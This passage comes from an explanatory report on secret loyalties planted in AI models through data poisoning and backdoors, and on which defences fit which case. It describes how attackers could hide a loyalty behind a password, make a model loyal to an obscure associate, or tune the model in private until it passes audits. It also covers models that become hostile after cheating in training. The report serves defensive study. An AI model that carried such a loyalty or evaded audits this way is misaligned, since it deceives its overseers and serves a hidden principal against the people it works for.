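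Suppose the ministry in case B asks the developer to audit its adviser. Under Plan C, the developer might certify a model the ministry is not using. Under Plan B, it would have to question the model the ministry uses about many countries and hope to notice the slant. Under Plan A, it could also examine every post-training example that mentions a foreign state and find out who supplied it.

The auditing game supports Davidson's view that access to data matters, but the poison that Draganov and colleagues made is a reason not to rely too much on that access. A complete record of the training data would still let the developer train small test models on each supplier's data and check which ones acquired the preference, but this could be expensive.

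Davidson thinks companies will probably have adopted Plan A by the time these attacks could be catastrophic, because AI systems could do much of the engineering. He would still put about 55% of additional research effort into Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C. Research on Plan B is urgent because companies are more likely to be relying on it if superhuman AI arrives within a few years.

### Are secret loyalties easier to catch than accidental misalignment?

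Banerjee argues that defending against secret loyalties is "strictly easier" than defending against misalignment that arises by itself. His five reasons all rely on there being an attacker.

Banerjee suggests that the procedure used to plant a loyalty might also help defenders detect it. They could run the procedure themselves, study the models it produces and look for the same signs in other models. The attacker will also want to check that the loyalty worked, so somebody has to be able to detect it. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, and results from TrojAI support his caution, since detectors often did worse when the attacker's training settings changed. An attacker can also check a loyalty with a password that the defenders don't have. The same approach could apply to some accidental misalignment, since researchers have deliberately reproduced the misalignment that follows from cheating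 in training and could look for its signs in other models.

Banerjee also expects attackers to use a company's own AI research systems to plant the loyalty, because the work will be too difficult for one person. The attackers would have to give these systems instructions in ordinary language, so defenders could monitor people's messages to them, which is much easier than monitoring the systems themselves. This precaution would be useful and take little effort. But Lamerton and Roger planted narrow loyalties without a superhuman assistant, and an attacker could prepare the data on machines outside the company. If one model passes the loyalty on to its successor, no person has to send a new message. The attacker might also tamper with the system that reads the messages. Bowers and colleagues reported in 2026 that 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier.

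The third reason is that different companies' models are unlikely to share a loyalty, because one attacker would struggle to get into every company. A government could give the same task to models from several companies and investigate when they disagree. Accidental misalignment, by contrast, might affect all the models at once if alignment turns out to be very hard. The argument is fairly strong for an insider's attack, but weaker for poisoned web pages or a data supplier that sells to several developers. Comparison is also harder on matters of judgement. Honest analysts can disagree about what a foreign state will do, so the government could not treat every disagreement between models as evidence of disloyalty. Banerjee himself thinks one company will probably pull far ahead of the others, leaving no equal model for comparison.

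Banerjee also argues that defenders need to catch each attacker only once. A company can dismiss and prosecute an employee who planted a loyalty in a model, then retrain the model with more confidence. But if a flaw in training caused the misalignment, the next training run may cause it again. This advantage depends on identifying the right person, and Banerjee acknowledges that it is weak against a state, which can recruit somebody else. Finding an accidental cause can have lasting benefits too. Once developers knew that cheating in training could lead to broader misalignment, they could fix the tasks that allowed it or use inoculation prompting.

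#### Can defenders list the likely principals?

Banerjee's last reason, probably the most useful in practice, is that only a limited number of people are plausible principals. He counts roughly 25 high-priority names among senior officials in rival and allied states and the leaders of AI companies. Technical insiders would add perhaps 500 to 2,000 lower-priority names. Nobody can make a similar list of all the goals a model might acquire by accident.

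Listing the names is easy compared with guessing when each loyalty will activate. With the right name and situation, Lamerton and Roger's automated tester succeeded at least 40% of the time, so 20 conversations would almost certainly include at least one success. An auditor who tried 25 names in 200 situations each, with 20 conversations per combination, would need 100,000 conversations, which an automated system could manage. Testing 2,000 names would take 8 million, which is expensive but not absurd.

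The auditor would find nothing if the loyalty needed a password that these conversations did not include. The test might also fail if the model recognised it or if none of the 200 situations triggered the loyalty. A model may treat a famous person unusually without being loyal to them, so auditors would need to run the same tests with comparable people. The list of people might also be incomplete, and an attacker who knew about it could make the model loyal to an obscure associate instead.

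That last possibility weakens all five reasons, because a human attacker, unlike a flaw in training, can adapt to the defences. Investigators have more to look for when there is an attacker, but that doesn't make every secret loyalty easier to detect than every accidental goal.

### When better alignment helps an attacker

Security measures and alignment methods usually support each other, as in Davidson's Plan A, but some alignment methods could also help an attacker. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider future AI that surpasses people in virtually every cognitive ability. Such an AI might take control from humanity if its goals differ from its designers', but if it reliably follows the people who control it, they could use it to dominate everyone else.

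The two authors regard this as a tradeoff rather than an inescapable dilemma, because developers could in principle align a system with the interests of everyone who matters morally. In practice, whoever controls the system can reapply the same training methods with different goals. Two of the methods they discuss, reinforcement learning from human ratings and directly changing a model's internal activity, can make a model either more honest or more dishonest.

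How much a malicious controller gains also depends on the kind of alignment. If a system shares its controllers' present goals but doesn't follow them when they change their minds, long and complicated plans could go wrong. A system that keeps up with its controllers' changing goals carries less risk of misalignment but is more useful to a dictator. Corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct it, has the same drawback. If authorised people can correct a model's goals, someone who seizes their position can replace those goals. Banerjee's attacker would want a model that is easy to change until the loyalty is in place and hard to change afterwards.

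Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some measures avoid the tradeoff. One is robustness research, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable on strange or hostile inputs without giving anyone a new way to choose the model's goals. Robustness could still make a badly chosen goal harder to change. They put more weight on governance, including independent risk assessments, clearer liability for harm and less pressure on companies to race one another. They admit their argument is speculative and covers only a few alignment techniques.

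#### Does progress in alignment make it easier to plant a goal?

Methods for giving a model good values would probably also help an attacker give it a secret loyalty. An attacker who wants the adviser in case B to serve one state, and to behave normally otherwise, needs precise control over what the model learns, and developers need much the same control to give it good values. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that the developers of constitutional AI, a method in which a model supplies the feedback used in training, acknowledged that the method could make harmful systems easier to train.

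Research on emergent misalignment could help an attacker in the same way. An attacker could use a penalty like Soligo and colleagues' to stop a model that writes insecure code from becoming openly hostile. The model would do less harm outside programming, but it would lose the hostility that might have revealed the attack.

Simpler attacks, such as planting gibberish or stripping safeguards, depend much less on progress in alignment. Audits and probes also help an attacker less directly than better training methods do, although an attacker who can run them in private can keep adjusting a planted loyalty until the model passes. That is a reason for developers to keep some tests secret, even though outside researchers would find secret tests harder to check.

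### Which defences suit which case

The table assumes that the developer in cases A, B and E keeps control of its weights. It also assumes that the attacker in case C does not need the developer's help. Case D could involve either an employee or an outsider with their own copy of the weights.

| Defence | Field | A: poisoned coding assistant | B: disloyal adviser | C: safeguards removed | D: insecure code and hostility | E: hostility after cheating |
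|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and signed weights | Security | Weak, since the poison is public text | Strong, unless the attacker can override them | No help | Can stop unauthorised fine-tuning by an employee | No help |
| Provenance records | Security | Useful for tracing the source afterwards | Useful for finding planted data | No help | Useful for tracing the dataset | Useful for finding the faulty tasks |
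| Insider-threat programmes | Security | Little help | Useful, but weaker against executives | No help | Useful if an employee is responsible | No help |
| Data filtering | Machine learning security | Partial | Weak against disguised data | Little help against fraud | May catch the flawed code | Weak, since the tests are at fault |
| Backdoor scanning | Machine learning security | Weak if the trigger and flaw vary | No help without a trigger | No help | Useful only if there is a trigger | No help |
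| Audits for hidden objectives | Alignment | Weak without the trigger | Promising with access to training data | Unnecessary, since the model complies openly | Good at finding open hostility | Good if the tests resemble the training tasks |
| Probes of internal activity | Alignment | Promising but unproven | Uncertain | No help once the user controls the model | Promising for the toxic persona | Uncertain |
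| Tamper resistance | Machine learning security | No help | No help | Slows a weak attacker | Little help | No help |
| Inoculation prompting | Alignment | Little help | Little help | No help | Limits the hostility if the trainer uses it | Limits the hostility, sometimes only on ordinary prompts |
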